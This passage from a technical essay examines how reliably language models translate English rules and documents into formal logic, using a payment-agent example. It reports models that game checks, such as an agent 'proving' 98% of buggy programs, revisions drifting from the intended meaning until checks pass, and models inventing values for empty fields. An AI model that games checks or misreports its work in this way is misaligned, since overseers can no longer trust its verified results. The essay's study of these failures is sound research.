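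A controlled language restricts the English instead. The engineer writes each requirement in a fixed sentence pattern, and the grammar gives every permitted sentence exactly one parse. The payment rule might read, "Before approval of invoice 17, the agent shall never pay invoice 17." Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, object that templates guarantee correctness only for requirements that fit them, and that complex nested conditions about time do not fit. They also say that structured languages such as FRET produce nothing a machine can check, which is too harsh on FRET, a NASA tool that generates temporal-logic formulas from its restricted English.

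Premise 4 of the critic's argument is false for a controlled language, because the grammar defines the correct formula for each sentence, much as ISO 8601 defines the correct reading of a date. Engineers can prove that a parser follows the grammar. The user still has to pick a sentence that expresses the intended rule. It is reasonable to ask this of a company that writes a payment rule once a year, but Dana will still answer emails in ordinary English.

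Quansah and Bonnah combine the two approaches. A neural network translates free English into an intermediate language with phrases such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a conventional parser converts the result into LTL. If T turns a formula into its intermediate sentence and T⁻¹ turns it back, then

T⁻¹(T(φ)) ≡ φ

for every formula φ, so this half of the translation loses nothing. As printed, though, their definition of T has no brackets. It turns both G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q into "always, p and q", although only G(p ∧ q) requires q at every moment. The working grammar presumably does have brackets, since the system has a step that repairs unbalanced ones and all 15 million formulas in a round-trip test came back with their meaning intact.

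The design leaves all the uncertainty in the step from English to the intermediate language. Quansah and Bonnah tested the system on requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. It produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 27.8% of them, compared with 16.7% when the network wrote LTL directly. The figure fell to 18.2% without a training stage that rewarded the network when its output parsed and was neither contradictory nor trivially true.

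Robots must also match the symbols in a formal rule to physical things. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes LIMP, a system that turns an instruction into explicit constraints and builds a map of the objects the instruction refers to. A planner uses both, and a person can inspect the robot's interpretation. Quartey notes that a goal such as having a book on the sofa does not capture an instruction to avoid some area on the way there. Similarly, "Benson's bill is paid" is a complete goal that leaves out Dana's approval. LIMP locates objects with learned vision models, so it has the critic's original perception problem as well as a translation problem, whereas the payment agent can refer to a row in a ledger.

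### Plans for a model checker

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, translated whole plans into state-transition models. The language model writes a true-or-false variable for each fact in the description, sets its starting value, and specifies how each action in the plan changes it. It also writes the goal in LTL as F goal, meaning the goal is eventually true. A program called a model checker then searches the state-transition model for a run in which the formula fails.

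GPT-5 correctly judged whether a plan was valid in 95.9% of the cases where the checker had input it could process. The checker had no usable input in 6.9% of all cases, and counting those as errors would lower the accuracy to about 89%. Asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long.

Ramani and colleagues still prefer formal verification because a direct answer comes with no guarantee. But the guarantee from verification applies to the state-transition model that GPT-5 wrote, and they found that some of these models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. A correct verdict is also weak evidence of a correct translation, since only two verdicts are possible and a faulty model can produce the right one by chance.

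### Approving the meaning before writing the policy

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) has a reviewer, either a person or another language model, approve the meaning of the instructions in small pieces before any policy exists. AutoCedar first builds a schema that declares the vocabulary, then a map of which requests each sentence constrains, and then one short Cedar condition for each sentence.

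Translating a sentence into a formal rule requires settling questions the sentence leaves open. In AutoCedar's running example, a musician shares an album through an app. One sentence allows band members to download tracks, and the next reads, "The producer may also download any track." The second sentence could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could add a condition that band members must meet. The word "also" suggests a separate right. When the text leaves unclear whether it lists every permitted case, AutoCedar also asks the reviewer.

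Software then calculates a target from the approved pieces. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is a limit on what it may allow. For the payment agent, the floors would together contain every payment of 5,000 or less and every larger payment with an approval. The ceiling would exclude everything else. A model writes the policy but cannot change the target. Cedar's analysis tool then compares the policy with the target over all possible requests. If the policy is too permissive, the model receives an example of a request the policy should have denied and an instruction to tighten it. If the policy is too strict, the instruction is to loosen it.

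Vatsa and colleagues tried this with the small model GPT-6 Luna on 200 cases, each with a reference policy. The final policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote policies directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies satisfied their targets, but the targets were wrong. So the verifier had removed the errors in writing the policy, and the remaining errors were in interpreting the text. The study did not test human reviewers, so it is unknown how many of the 19 errors a person would have caught.

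### The gap between form and meaning

The best-known figures for this gap come from the survey by Dantas and colleagues, which reports that 96.1% of machine translations into PDDL were syntactically valid on the Planetarium benchmark, but only 24.8% to 34.2% were semantically correct. That range consists of two results from one study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o, given no worked examples, wrote problem files of which 96.1% parsed, 94.4% had a solution and 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained further on the benchmark's own data, reached 34.2% correct. The study also covered o1-mini and two smaller Gemma models, and all the models date from 2024.

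Zuo and colleagues used three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Each text describes a starting state and a goal. Some texts state every fact, as in "b2 is on b3", while others summarise, as in an instruction to turn each stack upside down. The model receives the domain file and writes only the problem file.

Scoring is difficult because many different files can describe the same problem. A goal may leave out a fact that has to be true anyway, for example. The scoring program therefore works in stages:

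1. It turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and links from each fact to the objects it concerns.
2. It adds to the goal all the facts that must be true whenever the listed ones are.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching between the nodes of the model's graph and those of the reference that preserves every link and label.

Where the text does not specify which blocks to use, the program accepts any choice. Zuo and colleagues proved that the program accepts a file exactly when the file describes a problem equivalent to the reference. Running a planner cannot replace this comparison, because a planner will also solve the wrong problem, as the 94.4% figure shows.

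Hand-written templates generated the benchmark's texts to match its formal problems, so correctness has a formal definition. Real instructions have no matching formal problem. The benchmark therefore tests translation only on English for which premise 4 is false. Even there, models from 2024 failed most of the time.

The 24.8% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the texts. Two of the three domains do not sort objects into types, but models kept adding types, most likely because many published versions of these domains include them. Accuracy rose substantially when the scoring ignored types. Adding types departs from the supplied vocabulary, and a strict planner could reject the file, but it is a different error from getting the goal wrong.

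Results with later models depend heavily on the test. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 mini on 60 Planetarium problems and let it revise its answers up to twice. It matched the reference on 26.7% of them without a worked example in the prompt, and on 41.7% with one. On the same kinds of problem from AutoPlanBench, it scored 84.2% without an example. AutoPlanBench's descriptions are easier to translate because they come from templates that put the facts directly into words. Rosa and colleagues saw the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Many files passed the automatic checks, but the share that matched the reference varied more.

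Revision did not always help. On three further AutoPlanBench domains, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% as GPT-4.1 mini revised them in response to objections from the planner, the checking software and a critic (the same model with a different prompt). The test required a strict match, so some of the revised files may have been acceptable alternatives. Still, a model that revises its work until the checks pass may move away from the original meaning.

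Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, obtained much better results with six models from 2025. They collected 90 goals, such as "Eliminate bot b1", mostly for testing video games. Half of the goals could not be translated in the domain supplied, and the right answer was to say so. The models were correct in 92% to 96% of cases. The models had to write only a goal, whereas Planetarium also requires a complete starting state, which may contain dozens of facts. A human expert also reviewed any formula that differed from the reference and accepted it if it was valid.

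| Test | Output | Well formed | Right meaning | Standard for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zuo and colleagues) | PDDL problem files | 96.1% | 24.8% | Graph comparison with a reference |
| NeuroNL2LTL (Quansah and Bonnah) | LTL formulas | 93.7% | 27.8% | Logical equivalence to a reference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Tagliaferro and colleagues) | Queries for a model checker | 95.8% | 77.8% | Hand-written queries, with equivalents allowed |
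| GPT-6 Luna in AutoCedar (Vatsa and colleagues) | Cedar policies | 98.5% | 89.0% | Same permitted requests as a reference |
| Six models from 2025 (Balyo and colleagues) | PDDL goals or refusals | Over 99% | 92% to 96% | A reference or a human expert |

More than 93% of the output is well formed in every row, but the share with the right meaning ranges from about a quarter to nearly all. The rows can't be compared to measure progress over time, because the tasks and standards differ. Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage of their method on hand-corrected input, so their results exclude the errors that would accumulate if the stages ran one after another. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

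The mistakes resemble the faulty payment rule. Quansah and Bonnah found that 71.6% of their system's errors were formulas that passed the automatic filter because they parsed and were neither contradictory nor trivially true. In a sample of 100 such formulas, 41% had an operator in the wrong place. For example, G(due → F paid) requires that whenever a bill is due, the agent eventually pays it. Moving one bracket gives (G due) → F paid, which requires a payment only if the bill is due at every moment. In another 28%, the system confused similar operators, such as U and W.

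### Concerns that have no symbol

A translation can use every declared symbol correctly and still leave out something the user cares about, because nobody declared a symbol for it. If every declared variable has the same value in two situations, every formula over those variables has the same truth value in both, so no rule written with them can permit one situation and forbid the other.

This is why the payment rule cannot deal with a change of bank details. If the agent overwrites the account number after Dana has approved Hartley's bill, the record becomes identical to that of a bill that had the new account when she approved it. The company wants the agent to pay in the second case but not if a fraudster sent the new details, and no formula over the existing fields can tell the two apart. An engineer has to add the account that Dana saw to each approval and extend the rule:

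∀p : Payment. p.amount > 5,000 ⇒ ∃a : Approval. a ≺ p ∧ a.invoice = p.invoice ∧ a.account = p.account

When a model needs a symbol that doesn't exist, it may invent one. In *A Pilot Benchmark for NL-to-FOL Translation in Planetary Exploration* (2026), models translated long mission descriptions into logic without a fixed vocabulary. They introduced predicates that had no basis in the text and missed important parts, especially those that came late or were in complicated sentences. With a declared vocabulary, the type checker easily catches invented predicates because it rejects any unknown symbol, but it doesn't catch omissions, because leaving something out introduces no unknown symbol.

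Balyo and colleagues list "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" among the goals that a model can translate. In their test, however, the models had to return only a goal clause, which states what must be true at the end and cannot express speed. A formula that requires 40,000 resources therefore counts as correct, even though it omits the request for speed. They list as untranslatable a goal to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes, where the time limit is harder to overlook.

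The model may also use the available symbol closest in meaning. In the album example, a schema could give each user a role, so that "band members may download any track" becomes a test of whether the role is "band member". A member of any band could then download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can reveal the error, since every check uses the same vocabulary. In their run, the model proposed a better schema that linked each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members.

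A policy can also make wrong decisions when its vocabulary is broad enough to express most requests. One test of AutoCedar used requirements for a medical records system and 208 requests with known correct answers. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the schema and policy directly, it chose generic resources and actions. Its schema could express 189 of the requests, but its policy decided only 51 of those correctly because the vocabulary lacked distinctions that the rules depended on. AutoCedar's schema could express 181 requests, and its policy decided 179 of them correctly.

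When a rule can't be expressed in the formal language, the safest response is to report that. Balyo and colleagues found that models often wrote a formula anyway until the prompt listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. Even with that prompt, each model wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. Tagliaferro and colleagues add a separate stage in which a model sorts requirements by whether the formal model can express them. They also classified the 71 requirements by hand and judged 19 to be inexpressible. The sorting model agreed with their classification 88.7% of the time.

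Filtering in this way is more honest than forcing a translation, but it leaves more than a quarter of the requirements outside the proof. People who rely on the system need to see a list of the excluded requirements. Otherwise, they may not realize that "all requirements verified" covers only those that could be expressed formally. To shorten this list, AutoCedar proposes new schema entries when a condition needs something the schema lacks, and a reviewer approves each one. Even so, the finished schemas could not express 46 of the 316 requests in the study's three collections, partly because some source sentences described workflows rather than permissions.

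Planetarium supplies the predicates, so it does not test whether a model can choose them. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder test that supplies action names, objects, starting states and goals but withholds the predicates, so the model has to work out which properties of the world matter. An engineer who sets up the payment agent faces the same task with less help, because the instruction contains no hint that bank accounts can change after an approval. Each field the engineer adds, such as the account that Dana saw, must also be filled in correctly for every invoice.

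## How a translation can be checked without a formal original

Zuo and colleagues could score translations exactly because templates had generated each English text from a formal problem, which then served as the answer key. The payment rule began as an English sentence, so it has no answer key. Proving that a formula φ translates a sentence correctly would require a second formula ψ with exactly the sentence's meaning, and a proof that φ and ψ are equivalent. But anyone who already had ψ would use it as the rule and would not need a translation. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking meaning an open challenge.

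*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) calls the difficulty the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. Existing tools can compile an administrator's specification without a language model if it is complete and unambiguous, but if it is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's interpretation against. This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a person who cannot write a complete specification can often still say whether a particular payment should go through.

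Automatic checks on the formula alone reveal little about its meaning, and most of the wrong formulas from Quansah and Bonnah's system passed them. A successful proof can reveal just as little. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gave an agent a program verifier and 206 small Python programs, half of which had known bugs. When the agent could translate and prove each program in a single process, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. A second version, which hid the goal from the agent during translation, reached a verdict on 128 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were correct. Lahiri accepts that even this design cannot ensure a faithful translation.

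### Comparing independent translations

One substitute for ψ is another translation. Two models each write a formula, and a solver looks for a situation that makes one true and the other false, which means satisfying

¬(φ₁ ⇔ φ₂)

If there is no situation in which the formulas disagree, they are equivalent. Otherwise the solver can return an example. Suppose one model writes the payment rule correctly and another leaves out the condition that the approval must be for the same invoice. The solver might return a case in which Dana has approved Hartley's bill for 6,000 and the agent pays Benson's. The user can see that this payment is wrong without reading either formula.

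Comparing formulas is stricter than comparing their verdicts. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) examines wrong formulas that still give the right verdict on the problem at hand. For example, the two versions of the payment rule give the same verdict on every payment of 5,000 or less.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses redundant translation to check what chatbots tell customers about company policies. Amazon sells the system as Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first translates the policy document into logical rules, which people can correct. Several models (three in the main tests) then separately translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system approves a claim only if all the translations imply it and it follows from the policy.

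Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99%. An, Bayless and colleagues give the details in a later version of the paper under the same title, where they define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Their test set has 563 question-and-answer pairs, of which 377 are correct. They made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition. Over three runs, 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, a soundness of 99.4%.

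A system that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness. Amazon's system approved an answer in only 179 decisions, about 11% of the total, and withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. Of those 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%, which is the more useful figure for a company that acts on approvals. An and colleagues prefer soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They add that an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human agent.

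In the same experiment, the system gave 344 approvals with a single translation, of which 27 (7.8%) were wrong. Requiring three translations to agree cut the wrong approvals to 10, but mostly because the total fell to 179. At the single-translation error rate, about 14 of those 179 would have been wrong.

### When translators make the same mistake

Agreement is strong evidence only if the translators tend to make different mistakes. Let e be the error rate of each of two translators, j the probability that both are wrong, and s the probability that both give the same wrong formula. Both are right with probability 1 − 2e + j, so the share of agreed outputs that are wrong is

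s / (1 − 2e + j + s)

Suppose each translator is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of inputs, and if they make the same error on half of those, s is 0.5%. If they instead make the same error on 5% of inputs and never otherwise err together, s is 5%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Same wrong formula | 0.5% | 5% |
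| Different formulas | 18.5% | 10% |
| Share of agreed outputs that are wrong | 0.6% | 5.6% |

The second pair's agreed outputs are about nine times as likely to be wrong as the first pair's. Yet someone who saw only the agreement rates would prefer the second pair, which agrees on 90% of inputs, compared with 81.5% for the first. A third translator with the same 5% blind spot would not help. If it also erred separately on another 5% of inputs, all three would agree on 85%, and 5.9% of those outputs would be wrong.

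Translators are likely to share errors because they all read the same sentence, so they all lack any information it leaves out. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express time limits. They found that 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the five versions differed, and 37.5% were wrong when they matched. Different models would probably share fewer errors than one model sampled repeatedly. Some of the apparent errors may come from the benchmark, which pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that gives one of these instructions the same formula every time must be marked wrong at least once.

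The policy rules are another source of shared error in Amazon's system. It checked all three translations of an answer against the same rules, which in this test a model had written and nobody had corrected. In a case study on an airline's refund policy, after people spent several hours correcting the rules, wrong approvals on 62 test items fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%.

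One problem the reviewers found was an ambiguity in the airline's policy. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether this includes people who took the delayed flight. Three models might all choose the same reading, but only the airline can decide which one applies. Disagreement between translations can at least reveal such gaps. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that translating medical-device requirements repeatedly exposed hidden ambiguity.

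A grammar of English can provide a comparison that does not depend on a second language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses one to derive the possible readings of a sentence and certifies a formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. This comes closest to supplying the missing ψ, assuming every derived reading is a legitimate interpretation. But for "Don't pay all the invoices", the method could certify both a formula that forbids paying the full set and one that forbids paying any, so the user could not tell from the certificate which reading the agent had adopted. A grammar also derives readings only from the sentence's wording. The payment rule never states that the approval must be for the same invoice, so this kind of check might certify the faulty formula and reject the right one.

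### Round trips from text to logic and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a formula by translating it back into English. Their method has four steps:

1. A model translates the original sentence x into a formula y.
2. The model describes y in English, without seeing x. Call the description x′.
3. The model translates x′ into a second formula y′, without seeing x or y.
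4. A solver checks whether y and y′ are equivalent.

They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. When they differed, a model examined both sentences and both formulas, identified the first step that had lost meaning, and had that step redone. After up to three rounds, the formulas were equivalent for 78.9% to 85.7% of the rules. The rate reached 94.7% on the wildlife rules when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations.

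The comparison has a serious weakness, because x affects it only through y. If steps 2 and 3 work perfectly, y′ is equivalent to y however badly y represents x. The faulty payment rule would be described as "Every payment above 5,000 must follow an approval", and translating that sentence would produce the same faulty rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect a condition that both formulas omit. A mismatch shows only that something went wrong in describing y or translating the description, although a muddled formula is probably harder to describe.

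A small human check fits this analysis. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. With so few cases, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

A separate model compared each original sentence with its back-translation and found the two contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. This comparison does use the original sentence, but both texts are in English, so no solver can determine whether they match.

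A person could make the same comparison, and on reading "must follow an approval" might ask whose invoice the approval was for. But descriptions can be worded similarly even when the rules differ. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 cloud access policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Descriptions of the rebuilt policies scored between 90.7% and 96.0% for similarity to the original explanations, depending on the reasoning model, but the share of rebuilt policies that were equivalent to the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%.

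Round trips are more convincing when they start from a formal object. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) convert proof certificates into English and back, and a program compares each reconstructed certificate with the original. On 420 certificates, their system scored 90.0% on avoiding false facts in its explanations. For the payment agent, this kind of round trip could show that an English description matches the formula, but the user would still have to judge whether the formula matches the request.

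### Examples that a person accepts or rejects

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so software should make the user's judgements as easy and informative as possible. The TiCoder system does this with concrete examples. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they behave differently, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right.

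In one exchange, a user asks for a program that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder shows the user a test in which the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. The user rejects it because each shared element should appear only once, and TiCoder discards the candidate programs that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of the AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it.

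A short history of events could test the payment rule. For example, Dana has approved Hartley's bill for 6,000, and the agent pays Benson's bill for the same amount. If the user says that this should not happen, that answer rules out the faulty formula. The user's answer about a second history, in which Marlow sends bills for 2,000, 2,400 and 1,900, would establish whether the limit applies to each invoice or to each supplier.

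Choosing the histories carefully greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If a wrong rule gives the wrong answer in 1% of cases, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that 20 random tests will all miss the error. A single test on which the candidates disagree can expose it. But if every candidate omits the same condition, no test will make them disagree about it, so TiCoder's method has no basis for choosing a test that would reveal the omission. A test also can't reveal that the rule ignores a change of bank details if the record has no field for the account that Dana saw.

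Examples can also catch errors that experts overlook. Lahiri describes two automated measures of a specification's quality. A specification is sound on a set of examples if it accepts every correct output, and complete to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered outputs. Expert reviewers had rated one specification for the shared-elements task "strong". It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so it accepted an empty result even when the lists shared elements. The measures exposed this flaw. Across the whole evaluation, they revealed three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. The measures still depend on somebody knowing the correct outputs.

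### Precise summaries for reviewers

Examples show what a rule does in particular cases, whereas a summary can cover every case at once. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer to tell cloud administrators exactly which requests a policy allows. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts the policy into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
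2. It extracts from the automaton a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes all those requests.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern to make it easier to read.
4. Software counts the requests that the original and simplified patterns cover to measure how similar they are. If the similarity is below a threshold set by the user, the administrator gets the original pattern.

In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics. The policy allows access to everything, then denies access to everything except two groups of files. PolicySummarizer can replace these rules with a pattern that matches the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another. On 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the average similarity between the simplified and exact patterns was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

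In a user study, people reviewed changes to policies using either the summaries or the policies' raw code. On the hardest part of the task, the summaries raised accuracy from 39% to 93%. This is strong evidence that reviewers miss many errors because formal rules are hard to read. Reasoning models asked directly whether a policy allowed particular requests were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time (guessing would have scored 50%). Those models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

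A similar summary of the faulty payment rule might read, "The agent may pay any invoice up to 5,000, and any larger invoice once Dana has approved something." A finance director would probably notice the word "something." Amazon's system also renders its rules in English for non-experts, using fixed templates so that a language model can't distort the rules in the process.

Summaries have two limits. A similarity score gives every request equal weight, so a simplified summary could omit one dangerous payment and still score close to 1. A summary also describes only what the record's fields can express, so if no field covers a change of bank details, the reviewer would have to think of it unprompted.

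### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that outputs a set of candidate answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It requires n past examples with known answers and a score for how poorly an answer fits the model's predictions. The user chooses the failure rate α to tolerate. The method ranks the scores of the n right answers from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every candidate whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

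With 99 examples and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. The right answer to the new input also has a score, which is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 places with a probability of 90%. In general, if X is the new input, Y its right answer and C(X) the set,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The "equally likely" claim assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally probable. This holds if all the examples are drawn independently from the same source, but can fail if new inputs differ systematically from the old ones.

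*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robot instructions. The system builds an LTL formula one symbol at a time. At each step, GPT-4o proposes the next symbol ten times, and the system measures confidence in each symbol by how often it is proposed. If the conformal set contains one symbol, the system uses it. If it contains several, a second model, DeepSeek v3, produces its own set, and the system keeps the symbols that appear in both. If several still remain, the user picks one. To cover the whole formula, the system scores each past example at the step where the right symbol received the least support.

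Their theorem assumes that the instructions are independent draws from one distribution, that the system's settings stay the same, and that the user always picks the right symbol when it is on offer. Then an instruction ξ and its formula φ satisfy

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α

The sign ≡ means that the formula and the English instruction have the same meaning, a relation that, according to premise 4, nobody has formally defined. In place of a definition, Sundarsingh and colleagues supply a correct formula for each of 1,000 robot tasks. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, their system succeeded on 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of test tasks. The first two results are slightly below target, which chance can explain in a finite test. The system needed the user's help on at most 4% of tasks, compared with at least 30% without a second model.

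The answer key contains the researchers' own readings. One instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" an item. The word "while" allows two formulas that are not equivalent. The researchers kept the one that matched what they had meant and counted the other as wrong. They note that translation may be less accurate if the system's users read such instructions differently from whoever wrote the answer key.

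Wang and colleagues adapted the method to accept or decline a single formula, because planning software cannot use a set of them. Their theorem, which also assumes exchangeability, limits the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong. With that limit set at 10%, their system accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's formulas in signal temporal logic. The limit is a share of all formulas, not just the accepted ones, so as many as 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Amazon's soundness figure differs from its error rate among approvals for the same reason.

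With n examples, the method cannot guarantee a rate of accepted errors below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999 instructions with known translations. The guarantee can fail when the inputs change. Wang and colleagues set a threshold using the most complex instructions and then applied it to moderately complex ones. The rate of accepted errors reached 15.1%, above the 10% limit, and a filter designed to catch unusual instructions did not lower it.

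A company that writes one payment rule a year has no such collection of examples. A software vendor might, but its customers' rules would have to resemble those in the collection. The method works better for facts extracted from documents, because a company can collect thousands of invoices with known contents. Fraudsters can still break exchangeability by changing what they send.

### Whether the checks answer premise 4

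None of these checks provides a general definition of a correct translation. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but not that either one matches what the user meant. Tests and summaries help the user judge a translation more efficiently, and conformal prediction relies on judgements that people recorded earlier. Premise 4 therefore holds for ordinary English, and the checks only lower the error rate. Measuring the reduction also takes human judgement, because only someone who knows the right formulas can count the errors that translators share.

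For rules, however, a company can avoid the problem by adopting the formula as the rule. Suppose the finance director reads an exact summary of the payment rule, tries a dozen test cases and signs the formula as company policy. The English sentence then only explains the formula, so there is no translation left to prove correct. A missing condition would be a flaw in the policy, like a badly drafted clause in a contract. Signing does little good if the director misunderstands the formula, so the improvement from 39% to 93% matters more here than any agreement between models.

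Nobody can adopt a reading of Dana's email in the same way, because she made her decision before the model read it. The finance director cannot make "approved" true by signing the record. Dana could confirm each record herself, but her confirmation would then be the approval, and the agent would no longer need to interpret her email.

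## How reliably models extract facts from documents and web pages

A company can approve a payment rule once and use it for years, but every new invoice needs its own record. Two hundred invoices with five fields each (supplier, amount, currency, due date and bank account) add 1,000 variables to the world model. An employee who checked all of them would have to reread every invoice, so the agent would save little work.

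Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, describe the task as a function:

(document, schema) ↦ (structured data, evidence)

The schema lists the fields to fill, with a type and a short English description for each. The evidence is the place on the page that each value came from. An invoice from Marlow might go through these steps:

1. Software opens the PDF and turns each page into characters, an image or both.
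2. The model finds the relevant passages, such as "Total: 1.900,00" and "Payable within 30 days".
3. It puts each value into a field of the schema.
4. It converts the values to standard units and formats. "1.900,00" becomes 1900.00, and 30 days after the invoice date of 13 November becomes 2026-12-13.
5. It matches "Marlow & Sons" on the letterhead to the supplier Marlow in the ledger.
6. It records each value's provenance, meaning the file, page and passage it came from.

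*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) divides the skills needed to read receipts and invoices into basic perception, formatting, semantic reasoning and structural parsing. Models must also interpret the schema's descriptions, since "amount" could mean the total with or without tax. When Zhang and colleagues ran several systems on the same documents, some of the systems' disagreements arose because a description had more than one defensible reading. They reworded those descriptions until the systems agreed.

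### Constrained decoding

Other software can use a record only if it fits the schema. Many extraction systems ensure this with constrained decoding, which blocks any output that would break the schema. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it gives every token t a probability p(t). The decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, and sets m(t) to 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The model then chooses using the adjusted probabilities

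p′(t) = m(t) p(t) / Σᵤ m(u) p(u)

where the sum covers all tokens u. After the label "amount", for example, a digit remains possible but the word "roughly" does not. If the software computes m correctly and the model finishes the record, the record must obey the schema. Engineers can prove this because the schema defines exactly which outputs are valid. But 480.00 and 4800.00 are both valid numbers, so the proof does not show that the model copied the right one.

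Decoding tools do not support every schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six decoding tools on most of them. It measured both declared coverage, the share of schemas that a tool accepts, and empirical coverage, the share for which its output is valid. On simple schemas for function calls, the open-source tool Guidance had a declared coverage of 98% and an empirical coverage of 96%. On schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the figures were 60% and 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of those larger schemas, but its output was valid for every one it accepted.

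Some tools instead allow outputs that the schema forbids. An official test suite divides the features of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, into 45 categories, and a tool called XGrammar allowed at least one forbidden output in 38 of them. These results date from early 2025, and developers may have fixed some of the faults since.

Findings differ on whether the restriction affects content. Geng and colleagues found that it raised a small model's scores on three reasoning tasks by up to about 4 percentage points. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured changes of −0.7 to +3.3 points in the share of correct values for three models.

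Larger schemas caused more trouble in *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Using the model providers' own schema-enforcement modes reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, largely because the providers rejected one of the five schemas. GPT-5's score on credit agreements also fell, from 86.9% to 70.0%.

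Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how blocking a token could corrupt a value. A model is about to write "89,000", but the schema does not allow commas, so the model writes "890000" instead of "89000". In a payment record, the amount would be ten times too large but would still have a valid type.

A model may also invent a value for a required field when the document doesn't contain one. *PhantomFill* (2026) found that changing the output format could raise the rate of invented values from 2% to 100%. Schemas should therefore let a field be null (explicitly empty). Fixed lists need a similar option for values they don't include. If the supplier field accepts only suppliers already in the ledger, a bill from a new supplier forces the model to name the wrong one.

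### Six ways to misread an invoice

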